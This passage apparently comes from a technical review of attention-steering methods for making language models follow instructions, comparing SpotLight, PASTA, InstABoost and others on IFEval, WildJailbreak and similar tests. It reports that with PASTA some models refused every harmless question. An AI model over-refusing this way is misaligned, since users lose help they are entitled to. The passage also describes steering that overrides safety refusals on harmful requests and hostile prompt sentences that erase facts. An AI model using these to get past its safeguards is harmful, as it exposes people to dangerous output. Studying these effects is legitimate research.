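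Venkateswaran and Contractor tested the widest range of models, seven in all, from Qwen2.5 3B to Qwen2.5 72B. They used a target of 0.10 throughout and compared SpotLight with the unmodified model and with PASTA. The table gives simple averages over the seven models. ManyIFEval puts 10 of IFEval's constraints into each prompt, and HotpotQA asks questions that need facts from two paragraphs out of ten:

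| Test | Measure | No steering | PASTA | SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Prompts with every constraint met | 43% | 44% | 51% |
| ManyIFEval | Prompts with every constraint met | 17% | 18% | 23% |
| HotpotQA | Exact match | 50% | 52% | 55% |

SpotLight improved on the unsteered model in all 21 comparisons. It also helped large models, raising Llama 3.1 70B's IFEval score from 45% to 54% and Qwen2.5 72B's from 49% to 55%.

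The scores without SpotLight are strangely low, however. Qwen2.5 7B satisfied 59% of IFEval's individual constraints without SpotLight and 66% with it, whereas Qi and colleagues report 80.6% for the same model without steering. One possible reason is that Venkateswaran and Contractor had another language model rewrite the prompts to list all the constraints after the task, so that they were easy to mark. If the rewriting made the constraints harder to follow, some of SpotLight's gain may only offset that difficulty.

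The HotpotQA result has a different weakness. SpotLight emphasised the two supporting facts marked in the benchmark's labels, while the unsteered model ran without that information. The experiment shows that a model can use emphasis on the right sentences, but users can't apply the method this way unless they know which sentences to emphasise.

In five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with SpotLight. Repeating the instructions at every turn reduced the decline to around 5%, but SpotLight was still more accurate at each turn. On ComplexBench, emphasis helped most with structural requirements, including templates and punctuation. It helped somewhat with topic and style, and not at all with "utility" requirements such as being supportive.

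The effect of steering depends on which attention heads are steered. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering one head in one layer, or all heads in one layer, often gave lower IFEval scores than no steering. Steering the same head position in every layer helped, and steering all heads in all layers helped most. This fits the idea that the instruction's information is spread over the whole model, and suggests that amplifying a few "instruction heads" may not be enough.

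SpotLight also slowed Llama 3.1 8B from 3.70 to 4.91 seconds per IFEval prompt, because it needs access to the attention weights, which rules out some of the usual optimizations for speed and memory. The tests did not include very long answers.

### When a model refuses everything

Refusals are a hard test of steering because a model can fail by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. Venkateswaran and Contractor gave models a list of forbidden topics, told them to respond "I cannot answer" to anything on it, and used SpotLight to emphasise these rules. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests mixed with harmless ones that look harmful, SpotLight raised the refusal rate by 6.2% on average and the rate of refusals in the exact wording by 9.7%. Llama 3.1 8B gained 28.3% on the exact wording. The models answered harmless questions about as often as before on average, though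 two answered them slightly less often.

With PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless question. They followed the instruction to refuse but ignored the part of the rule that said to answer otherwise. When Venkateswaran and Contractor raised SpotLight's attention target, refusals of both harmful and harmless requests increased. Changing the target hardly affected results on IFEval, so a setting that is safe for one task can be too strong for another.

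A separate reward model, trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, was used to compare steered with unsteered answers. The steered answer won between 49% and 58% of the time on IFEval, ManyIFEval and ComplexBench. This is good evidence that a target of 0.10 does no general harm to the writing. But the reward model scores the whole answer and may favor compliance with instructions, so a steered answer could win even if it lost some content.

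*The Safety Operator* adds that SpotLight and a newer method, DIRECTER, can strengthen an instruction or leave it unchanged, but cannot weaken it below its normal level when a safety rule is causing false refusals. A negative bias would do this, but a program would need a way to identify which requests are harmless.

### A theory of competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues build their theory of boosting on Logicbreaks, an earlier mathematical model of a transformer that applies if-then rules. In the running example, the instruction supplies the rule "if this is a summary, use three bullets". The report supplies others, such as "if this is about last year, mention that profits fell". The model keeps a list of facts that are currently true, and a rule applies if its "if" part is on the list. Attention then mixes the "then" parts of all the rules that apply. A fact becomes true if its total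 in this mix reaches 2/3 and stays false if the total is at most 1/3.

The theory makes three main assumptions:

- All applicable rules have the same attention score before steering, and all others have a score at least λ lower.
- Every rule adds its conclusion with the same strength μ.
- The bias B is smaller than λ, so that boosting never sets off an instruction rule that doesn't apply.

Now let m rules from the instruction and k competing rules be applicable. Apart from a tiny amount of attention that leaks to other rules, the weights are

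each instruction rule: e^B / (m e^B + k)

each competing rule: 1 / (m e^B + k)

A hostile sentence in the prompt might try to erase a fact that is already true, or to force in one that doesn't follow. To succeed, its strength has to exceed a threshold that grows with the denominator. A boost therefore multiplies the strength it needs by

(m e^B + k) / (m + k)

With two instruction rules, eight competing rules and e^B = 10, this is 28/10, or 2.8. With 98 competing rules, it is 118/100, or 1.18. Each step of the model's own output adds another competing rule, so a constant bias gives less protection as the answer grows, which is consistent with Xiang's dilution formula.

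The same denominator explains over-focus, in which the model satisfies the instruction and neglects the rest. A helpful rule from the report adds μ / (m e^B + k) to its fact. Let μ be 20, again with two instruction rules and eight competing ones:

| Factor e^B | Total for a fact stated once | Total for a fact stated twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no boost) | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

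At a factor of 20, the fact stated once falls short of 2/3. The summary then has three bullets but doesn't mention the fall in profits unless the report states it twice. The theory thus predicts that steering should hurt most when the answer depends on a detail that appears only once. None of the steering experiments tests this directly.

Guardieiro and colleagues tested the theory on a small transformer trained to apply such rules. With a larger bias B, it took more repetitions of a hostile sentence to make the model forget a fact or skip a rule. On prompts without hostile sentences, accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% as B rose to 2.5.

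A chat model is much further from these assumptions. Its attention heads give different scores to different relevant tokens, many heads put most of their attention on a sink token, and "write with a funny tone" isn't an if-then rule. Nobody can count m and k for a real prompt, so a user can't use the theory to choose a safe bias. The theory is better read as a worked example of how a boost could go wrong.

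Guardieiro and colleagues prove that SpotLight, a rival method, can suppress helpful context, but their proof wrongly assumes that the instruction ends up with at least the target share of attention. By Venkateswaran and Contractor's formula, it ends up with at most that share whenever SpotLight intervenes. For example, if the instruction's share in a head starts at 0.05 and the target is 0.40, the share rises only to 0.30. The experiments show that suppression is a real danger at high targets, but the theorem overstates it.

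### InstABoost on 15 tasks

The main experiments use Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Six tasks ask it to answer as if it felt a given emotion, and four to answer as if it sought power or wealth. Two order it to comply with harmful requests, one asks it to complete toxic sentences politely, and two ask for correct answers. The scores are averages for each group:

| Tasks | No instruction | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
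|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Power and wealth | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Harmful requests | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

In most groups, the plain instruction produces most of the improvement. InstABoost then adds 19 points on emotion and 7 on power and wealth. It adds nothing on correct answers, where the instruction is to give the factual answer. This is expected, because more attention to the word "correct" doesn't supply a fact that the model never learned. On toxicity, InstABoost scores 2 points below the plain instruction. The difference is well within the margin of error, although the paper states that InstABoost never harms the instruction's performance.

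The comparison slightly favours InstABoost and SpotLight over PASTA, because Guardieiro and colleagues tuned the strength of both on validation prompts for each task but kept PASTA's settings fixed. Each emotion task also has only 50 questions, so a 10-point difference on a single emotion is weak evidence that one method is better.

The increase on harmful requests is the most striking result in the table and the hardest to interpret. The instruction told the model to begin with "Sure," and then answer, but a safety classifier counted an output as a success if it was harmful. In both examples in the paper, the steered output is a short first-person statement on the topic of the request that doesn't begin with "Sure," or answer the request. If many of the successes are like these, the steering stopped the model from refusing but didn't make it follow the instruction.

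InstABoost's results on gemma-7b-it, an older Google model, are mixed. It raised the average score on emotion from 0.89 to 0.99 and the score on one wealth task from 0.38 to 0.84. On one power task it scored 0.34, compared with 0.36 for the instruction alone and 0.58 for PASTA.

Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated the steered answers for fluency and relevance on scales from 0 to 2. Averaged over the six emotions, Llama's fluency was 1.76 with the instruction alone, 1.74 with InstABoost and 1.42 with SpotLight. Fluency fell more on some individual tasks, such as sadness, where it dropped from 1.82 to 1.48 with InstABoost. Relevance stayed high as InstABoost's boost increased, but fell steeply with SpotLight at high targets. With a SpotLight target of 0.40, the model's response to a request to define art contained only statements of profound sadness.

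These ratings can't detect every case of over-focus, because the relevance judge ignores whether an answer is correct or complete. Another question in the sadness task is about the world's longest river. With the instruction alone, the answer includes a sigh, names the Nile and gives its length. With InstABoost, the answer is a lament about everything the river brings to mind, and the published excerpt ends without naming it. Nobody scored the emotional answers for accuracy, so the paper's results wouldn't show this kind of loss and only partly test the hypothesis that more attention to an instruction means a better answer.

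### Later methods and repeated tests

Work from 2026 has moved away from boosting attention by a single fixed amount. DIRECTER, from *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), controls the strength of steering mainly by changing which layers it steers, rather than the size of the bias. The paper also distinguishes adding a bias to attention scores from altering the stored keys and values.

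*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) deals with prompts in which system and user instructions conflict. In one example where the model obeyed the wrong instruction, attention was concentrated on the user's words, particularly in the later layers. The paper argues that there is a limit to fixing this by boosting attention to the system's words and suppressing attention to the user's, because a token's effect depends on its value as well as its attention weight. For example, if a token's value would lower the right answer's score by 2 at a weight of 1, the token lowers the score by 0.2 at a weight of 0.10 and by 0.6 at a weight of 0.30. Raising attention to that token therefore makes the failure worse.

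Most independent tests of the older methods come from papers proposing rival methods. PASTA's original paper reports an average gain of 22% over few-shot prompting (prompts with worked examples) for LLaMA-7B on four tasks. In Venkateswaran and Contractor's tests, PASTA barely changed IFEval scores, and in Guardieiro and colleagues' tests, it improved results on emotions but worsened them on toxicity and correct answers. SpotLight improved every model in its own paper but scored below the plain instruction on three of Guardieiro and colleagues' five groups of tasks.

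None of these is a strict replication, because the tasks and settings differ. One team steered 75 heads with PASTA, while the other chose heads from the top 700 for each task. Competitors also have little incentive to tune a rival method well. Still, the results suggest that gains on one kind of task are a poor predictor of gains on another. The closest to an independent confirmation of GUIDE is Xiang's work on two small Qwen models, where a bias on the instruction also produced more answers in French. However, Chen and colleagues found almost no benefit from split-softmax in single exchanges with conflicting instructions.

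### Choosing tokens instead of changing attention

Attribution-guided decoding, a method from 2025, has the same goal but doesn't change attention. At each step, the model computes its probabilities as usual. An attribution method then estimates how much the score of each of the most likely next tokens depends on the instruction, and the program chooses the token whose score depends on the instruction most.

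Suppose the prompt asks for a summary in French, and these are the candidates for the first word (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Probability | Attribution to "in French" |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Le | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| This | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Ordinary decoding would most often start the summary with "The" and continue in English, whereas attribution-guided decoding starts it with "Le", and the rest will probably be in French.

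Attention weights could not be used to make this choice because they are the same for all three candidates, whereas each candidate has its own attribution. The method also doesn't change the model's internal computation, and it selects only words to which the model assigns a high probability. This avoids the collapse that a large attention bias can cause, but the method can't help when no likely candidate follows the instruction.

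A candidate can also depend strongly on an instruction and still violate it. If a prompt says not to use the word "Paris", naming the word may make "Paris" more likely, as Rana found in a minority of prompts. A program that picks the candidate with the strongest positive link to the instruction could then choose the forbidden word. The program must also compute an attribution for every candidate at each step, which takes far more computation than adding a constant to some scores.

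A gain from this method would support the claim that a token's measured dependence on the instruction is a useful sign of compliance. Unlike a gain from steering, it would not show whether the model should have attended to the instruction more.

### What a gain proves

Unlike the correlations in earlier sections, steering experiments compare outputs for the same prompts with and without steering, so difficult prompts or long texts can't explain why the steered model does better. GUIDE doubled the share of French summaries on the same texts, so the attention bias it added caused the increase. Extra attention to the instruction can therefore improve adherence for that model, task and steering strength.

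The success of steering doesn't show that the original failures came from too little attention, and GUIDE's own data are evidence against that explanation. In the unsteered model, raw attention to "Summarize in French" correlated only weakly with compliance (0.13). If too little attention to those words usually caused the English summaries, the correlation should have been stronger, unless the signal lay in a few attention heads. More likely, the model tends to answer in the language of the text, and giving the instruction extra attention overcomes that tendency.

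Steering may also put the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training. For example, if a head gives 0.60 of its attention to the sink, 0.10 to the instruction and 0.30 to the report, multiplying the instruction's odds by 10 changes these shares to 0.32, 0.53 and 0.16. The head was mostly idle and now writes the instruction's content into the residual stream. If hundreds of heads do this at once, adherence may rise because the model receives many extra copies of the instruction, which isn't how it follows instructions without steering. High settings produce nonsense, which shows that steering can push a model far from its normal state, and settings that work might cause a milder version of the same disturbance.

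As a control, a researcher could boost attention to an irrelevant passage by the same factor as the instruction. Suppose the instruction and an irrelevant sentence each start with 0.10 of a head's attention, and the question has 0.30. Multiplying either 0.10 share by 10, then rescaling all shares to sum to 1, cuts the question's share to 0.16. The question therefore loses the same amount in both conditions, but different text gains it. If adherence rises only when the instruction is boosted, the instruction's content must matter. If adherence rises in both conditions, the cause may simply be reduced attention to text that interfered with the instruction.

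The papers on GUIDE, SpotLight and InstABoost report no control in which unimportant text was emphasized, and Venkateswaran and Contractor list this as future work. Xiang's experiment included such a control but didn't test whether the model followed instructions.

The control seems especially necessary for harmful requests. Guardieiro and colleagues compared InstABoost with a group of methods that add vectors to the model's internal state, including one they call "Random" but do not define. Random scored 0.83 on these requests, higher than InstABoost (0.59) and every other method. If the name means that the added vector was random, adding it overcame refusals more often than emphasising the instruction did. This result needs checking, because two other rows in the same table are identical and one of them contradicts the paper's detailed results.

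Another gap is that these methods only increase attention. Reducing attention to instructions the model already follows would test more directly whether low attention causes ordinary failures. If the model switched to English after a modest cut in attention to "Summarize in French", within the range that occurs naturally, low attention would at least be a possible cause of the English summaries it produces without intervention.
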